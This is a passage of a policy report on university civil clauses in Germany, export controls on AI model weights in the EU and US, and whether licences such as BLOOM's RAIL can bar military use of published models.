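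### Kassel, Paderborn and Bremen in 2026

Pressure on the clauses has grown since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and in 2026 several universities reconsidered theirs. Paderborn University's senate changed the wording of its clause on 8 July. The student parliament's *Stellungnahme Zivilklausel* calls the change a de facto abolition and criticises the process as opaque.

Universität Kassel had a clause much like Darmstadt's. Its 2023 charter (*Grundordnung*) committed research and teaching exclusively to peaceful goals and said that they should serve civilian purposes. The replacement leaves out the explicit commitment to civilian purposes. *Zivilklauseln unter Druck* (Hog, 2026) describes the draft, which encourages researchers to contribute to peaceful coexistence and to be aware of how hard it is to separate civilian from potentially military uses.

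The University of Kassel's senate voted on 4 November to change the university's civil clause (dpa-AFX, *Uni Kassel ändert Zivilklausel*, 2026). In a student ballot, 82% had voted to keep the old clause. A staff initiative had collected 876 signatures from staff and supporters, according to a union group's statement published by the university.

Stephan Theobald, a hydraulic engineer who speaks for the senate, defended the change in a personal capacity in Universität Kassel's podcast *Zivilklausel*. He argued that a university charter can urge researchers but cannot forbid them anything, because the constitution lets them choose their own subjects. He said the same freedom would let him refuse if a minister from another party told him to stop studying climate change. People inside and outside the university had read the old clause as a ban, and he wanted to correct that.

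If Theobald is right about the law, the old clause never prohibited anything, and its effect came from people's belief that it did. His comparison with a minister is less convincing for a rule that scholars adopt through their own senate, such as Kassel's charter, than for one that politicians impose, such as Bremen's statute.

Theobald's other reason was dual use. He said a thermal camera is neither civilian nor military, because on a drone it can find people lost in a forest or soldiers to attack. Stefan Stache, a senate member who opposed the change, replied in Zivile Uni Kassel's *Zivilklausel Uni Kassel* (2026) that military use of civilian goods is nothing new. He argued that research should be judged by its purpose, and that people can still tell civilian purposes from military ones.

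Theobald and Stache agree on more than it seems, since neither would judge the research by the camera itself. Theobald looks at the eventual use, which nobody can know in advance, while Stache looks at the aim of the work. Stache's approach is the practical one for a committee that has to decide before the research starts, but a team that simply wants to train a strong language model may not have a specific aim to judge.

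Bremen still had its clause in early December 2026 but may soon lose it. The Christian Democrats (CDU) and the liberal FDP announced on 3 December that they wanted to abolish it and would go to court. Böhm reports that Henrike Müller, the Green politician who proposed the 2015 law and now heads the state's science ministry, also wants the clause abolished.

### Is "basic research" a usable boundary?

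Japan's defence agency describes what it funds as basic research, and a university might take that label to mean the work is safely civilian. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, studied how the US Department of Defense uses the same label. They narrowed 46,175 calls for grant proposals, issued by US government bodies between 2007 and 2023, to 7,187 documents from the Department. They searched these by keyword, grouped calls that recur from year to year, and sorted passages by theme to find material for close reading.

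Many calls for basic research mention military ends. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship defines basic research as study without specific applications or products in mind, then requires it to be "related to long-term national security needs". An Army call for research on lidar, which measures distance with laser light, suggests uses "in support of field artillery targeting". Another call funds basic research on an "Internet of Battlefield Things", with applied funding possible later.

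Widder and colleagues studied what the Department asked for and did not examine the projects it later funded. They present their reading as indicative and do not estimate how common such language is. Still, a few clear examples are enough to show that a committee cannot infer a civilian purpose from the words "basic research".

The line between weapons and other research is no easier to draw. Carnegie Mellon University, which gets 42% of its research funding from the Department, has no civil clause, but a debate in its computer science school relied on that distinction. Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, counted as "non-weapons" research because the university itself had not built any weapons onto it.

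The "basic research" label is some evidence of openness, since funders usually let researchers publish basic work. That addresses one of the Science Council of Japan's concerns, secrecy, but does not keep results away from an army. A committee would learn more from the funder's selection criteria than from the label. If proposals score higher for being useful to future weapons, the programme has a military purpose even when each project looks like pure science.

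### The consortium's model under each test

The multilingual model passes most versions of a civil clause if the consortium builds it as described, with a civilian grant and for job centres and municipal offices. Changing one fact at a time shows where the tests come apart:

| Project | Test of payer | Test of purpose | Test of partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The consortium builds the model for public services with a civilian grant | Passes | Passes | Passes, unless the software company also sells to armies |
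| University researchers adapt it for an army's intelligence reports, using the university's own budget | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| A defence ministry pays for the public-service model | Fails | Passes | Fails if a funder counts as a partner |
| An arms maker joins the consortium to build a job-centre chatbot | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Defenders of civil clauses would most want to stop the second project, but a test based on who pays would allow it because no military money is involved. A test based on purpose could stop it if the researchers disclose what they are doing. If they describe it as research on summarising long documents, which is also true, a committee may see no reason to object.

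A test based on who funds the research rules out the third project, which may be entirely harmless. The test is simple to apply and keeps a university from depending on military money, which was one of the Science Council's concerns, but it is a poor guide to what a model is for.

Neither the EU's grant condition nor any of the tests applies to a defence contractor who downloads the published weights. But unlike the grant condition, a university clause with a binding test of purpose would bar the university's own researchers from taking on a project to adapt the model for the contractor, even years after the grant had ended.

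That protection has gaps. The software company never adopted the clause, and a researcher who leaves to join the company is no longer bound by it. Kassel's old clause covered research, development, teaching and study, but did not mention "transfer", the university's exchange with business and government. Advising a contractor on how to run the model might have counted as transfer rather than research. The staff initiative wanted to add "transfer" to the clause.

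A university in Bavaria could not rely on a civil clause. Under the constitutional court's reading of the 2024 law, such a clause cannot stop whoever holds the rights to an invention from putting their results to military use. The court also said that the law does not entitle the armed forces to take other people's results without permission. If a model's weights are published, its licence already gives that permission unless it forbids military use.

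## How export controls treat published research and model weights

Export controls are government rules that require a permit before anyone sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Unlike a civilian-only clause, they can bind a user who never signed a grant agreement or worked at a university. Whether an exporter needs a permit depends on what the item is, where it is going and who will use it there. The rules treat publicly funded and company-funded models the same way.

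Export controls also have a different aim from civilian-only clauses. Governments use export controls to keep sensitive items from hostile states and from makers of weapons of mass destruction, and they routinely approve sales to friendly armies. A civilian-only clause makes no exception even for the armed forces of the funder's own country. Perfectly enforced export controls would therefore stop only some of the military uses that defenders of the clauses object to.

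### The EU's control list

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), defines dual-use items as those "which can be used for both civil and military purposes", including software and technology. This definition depends on what an item can do, whereas Horizon Europe's civil-focus rule depends on what its makers intend. Both the consortium's multilingual model and an ordinary laptop are dual-use items under the regulation's definition.

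Items that meet the definition need an export permit mainly if they are listed in Annex I. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, this list follows internationally agreed controls and changes periodically. It has ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace, and many entries set technical thresholds, such as the precision of a machine tool. Exporters need a permit from their national authority to send a listed item outside the EU, but most transfers between member states don't require one.

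"Export" includes sending software or technology electronically and making it available online to people outside the EU. If the consortium emailed listed software to a partner in Brazil, or gave that partner a password to its server, it would be exporting.

The European Commission's September 2025 update of the EU's dual-use control list added quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips, but no entry for the weights of general-purpose models. A model could still match an existing entry if its developers designed it specially for a listed item, such as a missile guidance system, but a chatbot for job centres would not meet that condition.

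Weights also fit the list's categories poorly. The list defines software as programs, and technology as the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. A file of weights is not a program in the usual sense, and it is not much like a manual either. When the US government tried to control weights in 2025, it classed them as technology.

China has controlled some AI techniques through a separate catalogue of restricted technologies. In 2020 it added to the catalogue the kind of personalised recommendation technology that TikTok depends on, which gave the government a say over any sale of TikTok that included the algorithm. A state can control an AI technique in this way while a company still keeps it secret, but control is much harder once the technique is published.

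### Exemptions for public material and basic research

Notes in Annex I exempt software and technology in the public domain, meaning any that is available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright does not count as such a restriction, so the consortium can keep its copyright in the model and still put the weights in the public domain in this sense.

The note on technology also exempts basic scientific research, which it defines as work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The note on software has no such exemption. The consortium would struggle to use even the technology exemption, because its project has a practical aim. Naming a civilian application helps a project pass Horizon Europe's civil-focus test but makes it harder to claim that the work is basic research under export-control law. A team that only wanted to learn how language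 models handle grammar could claim the exemption more easily but would find it harder to pass the civil-focus test.

It is less clear whether researchers need a licence to publish. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing a paper on how bird flu could become transmissible through the air. He obtained the licence under protest and went to court. In 2013 a district court sided with the government, partly because the findings were not yet public. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, which left the question open. If the EU ever listed model weights, the consortium might therefore need a licence for its first upload, even though nobody would need one to copy the files afterwards.

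The Regulation's preamble acknowledges that universities find export controls difficult, partly because of their commitment to the free exchange of ideas. The European Commission issued Recommendation 2021/1700 to help research organisations identify and manage the risks and comply with the law. This guidance is advisory and adds no new controls.

### The catch-all for unlisted items

Article 4 of the Regulation, which lawyers call a catch-all, can require a permit for an item that is not on the list. It applies if a national authority tells the exporter that the item is or may be intended for certain uses, including weapons of mass destruction and a military end-use in a country under an arms embargo. Exporters who already know of such a use must report it, and the authority then decides whether they need a permit.

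"Military end-use" covers only building an item into military goods, or using it as equipment to develop, produce or maintain them. It would probably cover a contractor building the consortium's model into a command system, but probably not a foreign army's personnel office using the model to draft letters.

It can also be unclear which countries are under an embargo. Russia plainly is, but the EU's embargo on China rests on a 1989 political declaration that does not clearly meet the Regulation's definition.

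The catch-all works best when an exporter has a customer. A company that sells a machine to a factory in Belarus knows the buyer's name and can ask questions. A team that uploads a model for anyone to use has no particular recipient and usually knows of no military plan, so the duty to report doesn't arise.

An authority could in theory warn the consortium before release that the army of an embargoed country wanted the model. The public-domain exemption might not protect the consortium, because it appears in the notes to the control list, and the catch-all covers items outside the list. On that reading, the authority could require a permit for the upload. The argument is untested, and it would be of little use once the weights were online.

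### The US exclusions

In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, do not cover published material. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software or technology counts as published when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. Authors may also send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a journal's editors and reviewers if they intend it to become public on acceptance.

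Most of the US rules on military end users also do not apply to published material, because they generally cover only items subject to the Regulations. In this respect the US exclusion is broader than the EU exemption, which on its face is an exception only to the list of controlled items.

However, the US exclusion has exceptions. Some published encryption software remains controlled, as do computer files that can be loaded into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun. These exceptions show that the exclusion is a policy choice. The government could write another exception for the weights of powerful models, though it might face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include free-speech protections in either case.

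Under a second rule, § 734.8 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), results of fundamental research that are not yet public fall outside the controls if the researchers intend to publish them. Research is fundamental if scientists ordinarily publish and share such results widely and the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

This test is about openness, so an applied project can pass it. The consortium's work would probably qualify if done in the United States. The civilian-only clause should not be an obstacle, because it leaves the team free to publish. A sponsor's right to veto publication would be a bigger problem.

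### What changes when the weights go public

To see the effect of these rules on one model, suppose that a control list did cover weights like the consortium's.

1. The consortium trains the model and keeps the weights on its own servers. It needs a permit to send them to a partner outside the EU.
2. It uploads the weights to a public site and lets anyone copy and share them. They are now published under US law and in the public domain under EU law, although the upload itself might have needed a permit.
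3. Other people can send copies abroad without a permit under the list.
4. The defence contractor fine-tunes its copy for intelligence reports and keeps the new version private. This derivative model is not public, so export controls can apply to it.

Export controls are stricter on a laboratory that sends its weights to one colleague abroad than on one that publishes them for everyone. A practical reason is that nobody can recall published weights. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. An article in Just Security adds that controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, ending the open access that defines such models, and would do little about domestic misuse.

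The fourth step is relevant to the critics' claim that no other law applies to downstream users. The EU's Common Military List, which member states use when they license arms exports, includes software specially designed for military command, communications and intelligence. The contractor's summarising tool might well qualify, in which case the contractor would need an arms export licence to sell it abroad.

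Export controls can apply to a downstream contractor, but only for the contractor's own product. Officials deciding on the export licence would consider the buyer and the likely use. They would have no reason to ask whether a civilian grant funded the underlying model.

### Licences and download gates

The EU and US definitions share a phrase about restrictions on "further dissemination". Whether a release counts as publication therefore depends mainly on whether the people who receive the weights may pass them on. Some common ways of releasing a model are easier to classify than others:

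| How the consortium releases the weights | May recipients pass on copies? | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Open download, with credit to the authors as the only condition | Yes | Published |
| Open download under a licence that forbids military use | Yes, often on the same terms | Probably published |
| Registration form that accepts everyone | Yes | Probably published |
| Download for approved applicants only | No | Not published |
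| Access through a website, with the weights kept private | Recipients never get the weights | Not published |

A ban on military use restricts what people do with the model, not who may have it, so on a literal reading the weights are still published. This is less certain if the licence obliges anyone who shares a copy to impose the same terms, because a regulator could call that a restriction on dissemination. The consortium could answer, at least in the EU, that the obligation is an exercise of copyright, which the definition disregards. There appears to be no court decision on this point for model weights.

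Download gates are harder to classify because they vary. Under the US rule, material offered by subscription counts as published if anyone who wants it can subscribe, so a form that only collects names and email addresses should not prevent publication. If the consortium checks each applicant and rejects some, the weights are no longer publicly available in the same way. If it also forbids recipients to share copies, the exclusion almost certainly does not apply.

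A consortium that screens its users would thus keep its model subject to export law. This could burden a university that has foreign partners, since a listed model would need permits. But it would help someone who wants to keep the model from certain armies, because a user who passed a copy to an embargoed state might be breaking the law as well as the terms of access.

### The US attempt to control weights

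The United States tried to control model weights directly in January 2025, days before President Biden left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's AI Diffusion Rule added a new entry, numbered ECCN 4E091, to the US control list, alongside much larger controls on AI chips. According to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, the entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

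The rule, as recorded in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), also covered weights that developers outside the United States produced in data centres with certain chips under US control, and it counted fine-tuned versions as foreign-made items. A licence exception let companies from a group of allied countries receive the weights if they stored them securely. A European consortium that trained a large enough model and kept it closed could have come under the rule.

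The entry did not cover open-weight models, as the National Law Review explains. It also did not cover models derived from them, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. Closed models were also exempt if they were trained with less computing than the most advanced open-weight model. If a company had published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer operations would no longer have been controlled.

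By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or word fragment) in the training text. If the consortium in the running example trained a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, it would need about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That is roughly a sixteenth of the threshold, so the entry would not cover the model even if the consortium kept it private.

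If the contractor then fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of military text, it uses about 4 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/60,000 of the lower of the two figures for derivative models. The military version would also have stayed outside the entry, even though the contractor never published it. A threshold based on computing power can cover the general training but misses the fine-tuning, which uses much less.

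The entry never took practical effect. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. BIS also promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

By late 2026 the threshold would have missed many of the strongest closed models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), adds that this figure includes the later stages of training and that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than that. To control capable models, a government would now need a much lower threshold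 or a different measure. A lower threshold would cover more publicly funded projects, but only those that kept their weights closed.

### Chips and single models in 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and sets no new control on weights in its place. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent out large amounts of computing to companies from certain countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), these are countries under a US arms embargo, including China, as well as Macau.

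BIS's reason is that such computing can train and run models that support military and intelligence work. The rule may slow an embargoed state that wants to train its own frontier model, but it is much less of an obstacle to one that downloads a finished model. A single server with eight modern AI chips could do the fine-tuning in the calculation above in only a couple of days, which seems far below a significant volume of computing.

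The US government also showed in June 2026 that it could control a particular model without an entry like 4E091. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam writes that Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that this followed a review of national security concerns.

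The order worked immediately because both models ran on servers Anthropic controlled. If the company had published the weights, the same letter could have stopped it from hosting the models but would not have affected existing copies. The episode also broadened the idea of an export, since customers of a hosted model receive its answers but not its weights.

Open models stayed under lighter rules. New US guidelines for reviewing the safety of frontier models reportedly exempt open-weight models from American companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). According to an article in Tech Policy Press, some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models to retaliate against Chinese developers for allegedly training models on the outputs of closed American ones. An industry campaign opposed the restrictions. The article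 calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that open models should still have to meet requirements to reduce risk.

### Domestic, allied and embargoed armies

Suppose now that the consortium is based in Germany and that its weights match no entry on the EU list. Three armies want a tool for summarising intelligence reports, and each could get the model before or after its release:

| Army | Consortium supplies the unpublished weights | Contractor or army downloads the published weights |
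|---|---|---|
| German | No export, so no permit | No permit |
| Allied, such as the French or American | No permit for an unlisted model | No permit |
| Embargoed, such as the Russian | Catch-all and sanctions apply | Usually no exporter who knows about the use |

Export law does not restrict the German army's use of the model at either stage, because a German contractor can download it, fine-tune it and deliver the tool without anything crossing a border. This case worries many supporters of university civil clauses most, since they often object to helping their own country's military.

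Export controls would also do little to keep the model from allied armies. France is in the EU, where most dual-use items move freely. A delivery to the United States would be an export, but the model is not on the EU's dual-use control list and the United States is not under an embargo. If the EU did list such weights, it could still make them easy to send to allies. It already has a general authorisation that covers exports of most listed items to close partners, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Norway and Japan. The contractor might need an arms export licence for the finished tool, but would normally get one for an ally.

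Publication therefore makes no difference under export law in the first two cases, because the law would have allowed the transfer anyway. Critics of civilian-only clauses are right that export controls do not stop these users from getting the technology, but that is because governments designed the controls to let friendly armies have it, not because of the publication exemption.

Publishing a model's weights does make them easier for the Russian army to obtain. If a Russian arms maker asked the consortium for a private copy to build into a command system, the consortium would have to report the request before sending anything, and EU sanctions could prohibit the transfer. If the weights are on a public site, the arms maker can download them without asking, and neither the consortium nor its government is likely to find out.

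Sanctions still provide some legal protection because they also cover services. EU sanctions on Russia prohibit technical assistance related to military goods, so a consortium member who helped the arms maker adapt the model could be breaking the law, even though anyone could download the weights.

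## Whether licences can forbid military use

The licence is the only one of the consortium's own rules that can accompany a published model. It sets out what people may do with the weights, and the consortium can include a ban on military use. If that ban bound all later users, even those who never signed the grant agreement would have to respect its civilian purpose, and the critics' claim that no licence binds downstream users would be wrong.

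### Permissive licences and the open-source rule

Most published models allow military use. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, classified the licences of 605,367 models and found that 62.8% were permissive, such as MIT or Apache 2.0. A permissive licence lets anyone use, change and sell a model for any purpose, mainly on the condition that they credit its makers. A defence contractor can therefore fine-tune an Apache-licensed model and sell it to an army without breaching the licence.

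A licence that bans military use is not open source in the usual sense. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the Open Source Definition, approves only licences that do not discriminate against "fields of endeavor". It gives bans on use in a business or in genetic research as examples of forbidden restrictions, and a ban on military use is the same kind of restriction. The rule exists partly because programmers combine hundreds of components, which they could hardly do if each had its own list of forbidden purposes. A funder that requires an open-source release therefore can't use the licence to keep the model civilian.

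### BLOOM and the RAIL licences

A use-restricted licence allows copying but forbids the uses it lists. The best-known family is the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). OpenRAIL licences, which belong to this family, let people use, modify and share a model free of charge, as long as they avoid a list of forbidden uses and pass the list on. Such terms are fairly common. Jewitt and colleagues put 19.0% of the models they studied into a category of AI-specific licences.

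BLOOM, an early example, resembles the consortium's model. BigScience, a collaboration of hundreds of researchers, built the 176-billion-weight model and trained it for three and a half months on Jean Zay, a supercomputer funded by the French government (*BLOOM*, 2022). BLOOM writes in 46 human languages (model card in *Stronger Together*, 2023).

BigScience (2022) had used the Apache licence for the resources behind the model but wrote new terms for the model itself, dated 19 May 2022. *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, which yjernite posted on behalf of BigScience, describes several conversations among participants about how to combine openness with responsibility. The RAIL organisation helped to draft the new terms and then adapted them, almost unchanged, for other models (Responsible AI Licenses, *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*).

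The full text, which AboutCode's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0* reproduces, lists 13 forbidden uses. None of them mentions armed forces, weapons or war. Some would still affect an army, while others restrict civilian offices more than soldiers:

| Use of the model | Likely position under BLOOM's licence |
|---|---|
| An army summarises intelligence reports | Allowed if lawful and if the summaries carry a notice that a machine wrote them |
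| An army selects people to attack from their online behaviour | Forbidden, as harm based on social behaviour |
| An army runs false accounts to spread disinformation | Forbidden on several grounds, including impersonation |
| Police officers summarise files for an investigation | Forbidden on a literal reading |
| A town hall drafts letters about residence permits | Forbidden on a literal reading |
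| A clinic interprets test results | Forbidden |

The licence term applied in the police and town-hall rows covers information for use in justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum. Its examples concern profiling, so a court might read it more narrowly. But if the consortium copied BLOOM's licence, it could restrict the municipal offices it wanted to help, while the contractor's tool for intelligence reports would be allowed.

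A RAIL-type licence can ban military use. The licence of ccBT, a small file-sharing project, forbids "military purposes", and Meta's policy for its Llama models has included a similar ban. The *Aitta Terms Of Use* from CSC, Finland's public computing centre, cover a hosted AI service and refer to "prohibited military, weapons, or surveillance purposes". The phrase appears in a passage on export controls, so it may cover only what the law already forbids.

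The consortium would have to decide whether "military" describes the user or the purpose. A ban on military users would exclude an army hospital that wanted to translate leaflets. It would also exclude a navy on a rescue mission, although the European Commission's guidance allows such a navy to be a partner in civilian research. A ban on military purposes would allow both, but people could still argue over whether payroll, recruitment and logistics count as military. Either ban would clearly cover military intelligence summaries.

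### The licences of recent public models

Recent publicly funded projects have mostly chosen permissive licences. One example is Apertus, a multilingual model from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. According to CSCS (2026), it was trained on the centre's Alps supercomputer and released under Apache 2.0 for research and commercial use. The first version came out on 2 September 2025 and version 1.5 on 24 July 2026, according to Hack Apertus, a series of programming events.

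The two universities added an acceptable use policy to the Apache licence for Apertus. The first version of the policy, as reproduced in *Apertus 8B 2509 ungated*, a copy of the model that another user posted, has no term on military use. Users agree to protect the universities against legal claims from third parties and to take responsibility for personal data. The policy also advises them to apply a filter that removes such data from the output.

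EuroLLM-9B is even closer to the running example. Its developers built it to cover all the official EU languages, with support from Horizon Europe, and released it under Apache 2.0 in December 2024. The EU's civil-focus rule covered the funded work, but the licence lets a defence contractor do what the contractor in the example does.

Teuken-7B, from the German-funded project OpenGPT-X, came out in November 2024 in two versions, one under Apache 2.0 and one for research only. The research-only terms would rule out a defence contractor's product, but also civilian uses such as a job centre's chatbot. OpenEuroLLM, a larger EU-funded project that began in 2025, announced at the start that it would produce open-source models. If their licences meet the Open Source Definition, they cannot forbid military use.

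These choices make sense for projects that want companies and public offices to adopt their models. But because of them, European public research has rarely tried licences that forbid military use, so any assessment of whether such licences would work rests more on legal argument than on experience.

### What the consortium would have to prove

Suppose the consortium publishes its weights under a licence that bans military use, and the contractor builds its tool anyway. For the ban to work, five things would have to be true:

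1. Someone owns a right in the weights.
2. The licence terms bind the contractor.
3. The terms pass to derivative models.
4. The consortium can find the breach.
5. A court will give a useful remedy.

A copyright owner can sue anyone who copies the work without permission, even if that person never agreed to a contract. A contract can work without copyright, but only against someone who accepted it. Because published models pass between many users, the consortium's position is much stronger if it has a copyright.

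### Does anyone own the weights?

Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that, in the United States, licences probably cannot forbid military use. They start from the fact that the US Copyright Office protects a work only if a human exercised "creative control" over it. The Office compares a user's prompts to instructions given to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to training, because developers choose the data and the method, but an automated process sets billions of numbers that no person wrote or chose.

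They also argue that weights are functional, because weights amount to a procedure for turning an input into an output. US copyright does not cover a procedure, process or method of operation.

Copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, even though people can't read it and a machine produced it. Copying all of a program's object code is infringement, so one could object that the contractor infringes by copying all of the weights. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original. They seem right about the numbers themselves, although no court appears to have considered the case of a developer who made unusually detailed choices about how the model should behave.

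A developer could claim copyright in things connected to the weights instead:

- The training data. A creative selection of texts can qualify as a compilation, but developers collect and filter most data automatically, and the model is not obviously a copy of the collection.
- The software that runs the model. Copyright probably covers it, but the contractor can run the same weights with other software.
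- Text that the model has memorised. A developer could plant passages of its own in the training data and then argue that every copy of the weights contains them.

Henderson and Lemley doubt that AI companies would try the argument from memorised text, because authors suing those companies make the same argument. A university consortium might have less to lose. A regional court in Munich gave the argument some support in November 2025 when it held that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models counted as copies. But that case, brought by the music rights society GEMA, concerned other people's works, and the ruling falls far short of showing that a few planted paragraphs could give control over a whole model.

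The consortium might also have a claim under the EU's database right, which has no equivalent in the United States. The right protects substantial investment in collecting data and does not require creativity. It might cover the consortium's multilingual text collection, but it is a poor fit for the weights, because EU law defines a database as a collection of items that people can access individually, and nobody can look up an entry in a file of weights. The consortium would be unwise to rely on owning anything the contractor needs.

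### Has the contractor agreed to anything?

Without copyright, the consortium needs a contract, which is easy to get from someone who downloads the model from the official page. To download Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, for example, a user has to click a button to accept the licence and use policy, and share an email address and username. US courts usually enforce terms accepted this way, and many enforce terms that a site merely displays prominently.

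Avoiding the contract is almost as easy. The person who reposted the first Apertus model advertised it as the same model without the "privacy-violating gating mechanism". The repost still displays the use policy, so a court might find that its users had notice of the terms, but they don't have to click to accept them. Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly re-upload open models with the licence terms changed or missing. A contractor who finds such a copy has made no promise to the original developer.

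Preemption is another difficulty in American law. Federal copyright law can override a contract that would create rights similar to copyright where Congress gave none. Courts disagree about when this happens. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court upheld the terms packaged with a telephone database, reasoning that a contract affects only its parties. In 2024, a judge in California refused to let X use mass-market terms against the data company Bright Data to control public posts that X did not own.

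Copyright preemption threatens a military-use ban less than it threatens other licence terms. Henderson and Lemley expect it to defeat many terms that stop customers from building competing models, because these restrict copying much as copyright does. They think some narrow "responsible use" terms have better prospects. A military-use ban should be helped by the fact that it doesn't try to shield the consortium from competition, but the consortium would still be using standard terms to control material it may not own.

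A German consortium suing a German contractor would not face this doctrine. The EU's Court of Justice took nearly the opposite view in *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), holding that EU database law does not prevent a database's owner from limiting its use by contract if neither copyright nor the database right protects it. National contract law still applies, including its controls on standard terms. A court might therefore well enforce the terms against a contractor in Germany who clicked "agree", even if nobody owns the weights.

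### Do the terms pass to derivative models?

BLOOM's licence defines derivatives broadly, covering both fine-tuned versions and new models trained on BLOOM's output to perform similarly. Anyone who shares the model or a derivative must include the use restrictions as an enforceable term and give recipients a copy of the licence. If everyone complied, a military contractor would receive the same restrictions no matter how many people had already altered the model.

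Suppose instead that a hobbyist fine-tunes the consortium's model, removes the ban and uploads the result under the MIT licence. The contractor downloads that version in good faith. If the consortium has a copyright, the hobbyist had no power to permit military use, so the contractor may be infringing without knowing it. If the consortium has only a contract, only the hobbyist has broken it. The consortium could sue the hobbyist, but that would not stop the army from using its tool.

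The Apertus policy has the same weakness. A contributor to the Open Source Initiative forum thread *Apertus* pointed out that someone who accepts the policy can pass the unmodified model on under Apache 2.0 alone. The next user has to follow only the Apache licence. The consortium could close this gap by putting the ban in the licence itself and requiring everyone to pass it on, as BigScience did, but this would not stop people who ignore the requirement.

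Training on a model's output is even harder to control. Henderson and Lemley argue that developers have no copyright in what their models write and that contract terms do not bind people who get the text after a user posts it online. A contractor could train its own model on answers that other people had published, without having the consortium's weights or licence.

### How often terms survive in practice

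Jewitt and colleagues measured how licences change as developers reuse models, a process they call licence drift. They searched GitHub, a site for sharing software, for Python code that used any of 9,112 popular models from Hugging Face. They found 136,375 projects whose code loaded one of these models, then compared each model's licence with the licences in the project's files.

Among 362,424 links between models and projects with known licences, 35.5% broke the terms of the model's licence by the researchers' rules. Projects kept non-commercial terms in 6.7% of cases and AI-specific licences in only 0.4%. In 84.9% of the violations, a project used a model with an AI-specific licence but carried only a permissive licence itself.

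The rate of violations depends heavily on which compatibility rules researchers apply. When Jewitt and colleagues applied two older sets of rules to the same links, they got 1.1% and 3.2% instead of 35.5%. The older rules were written for ordinary software and mostly leave out the duties in AI licences, so the 35.5% figure is more relevant to a ban on military use.

Even so, leaving the model's licence out of a project's files is not always a breach. Many programs contain only a line of code that fetches the model from Hugging Face, where its original terms are still displayed. The programmer has not shared a copy of the model, and BLOOM's duty to include the restrictions applies mainly to people who share or host one. The programmer may still have a duty to make users comply, so the legal position is arguable. The study does show that someone who reads only the application's licence will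 almost never learn of a ban on the model inside it.

A later study, *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), reports that AI-specific licences survived in only 4.2% of steps from model to application. This is ten times the earlier rate, but about 960 of every 1,000 applications would still drop the terms. The study warns developers that "a restrictive license is not enforcement" and advises them to add contracts or controlled access.

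Licensing paperwork is often incomplete before any application developer gets involved. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 93.4% of 6,664 models had no licence file. Their web pages may still name a licence, but a person who copies only the files gets no terms. Of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, 29.6% were listed with the model they were based on. Some of the others were presumably new models with no parent, so the figure doesn't show how many makers left one out.

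Some people do keep the terms. In *apertus v1.5 8b text*, a user called andreasmartin published a smaller version of Apertus with the original licence and use policy, and users get access automatically once they click to accept both. This took little effort, which suggests that many terms disappear because developers don't notice them or don't think they matter. Jewitt and colleagues found that developers could have fixed 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications by choosing a different licence for the application.

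### Can the consortium find the breach?

A consortium can find some licence breaches in public software. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) describes software that traced 12,180 GitHub projects to 3,988 language models by analysing the projects' code. The researchers checked 50 of the matches by hand, and all were correct. A consortium could use a similar search to look for its own model in published code.

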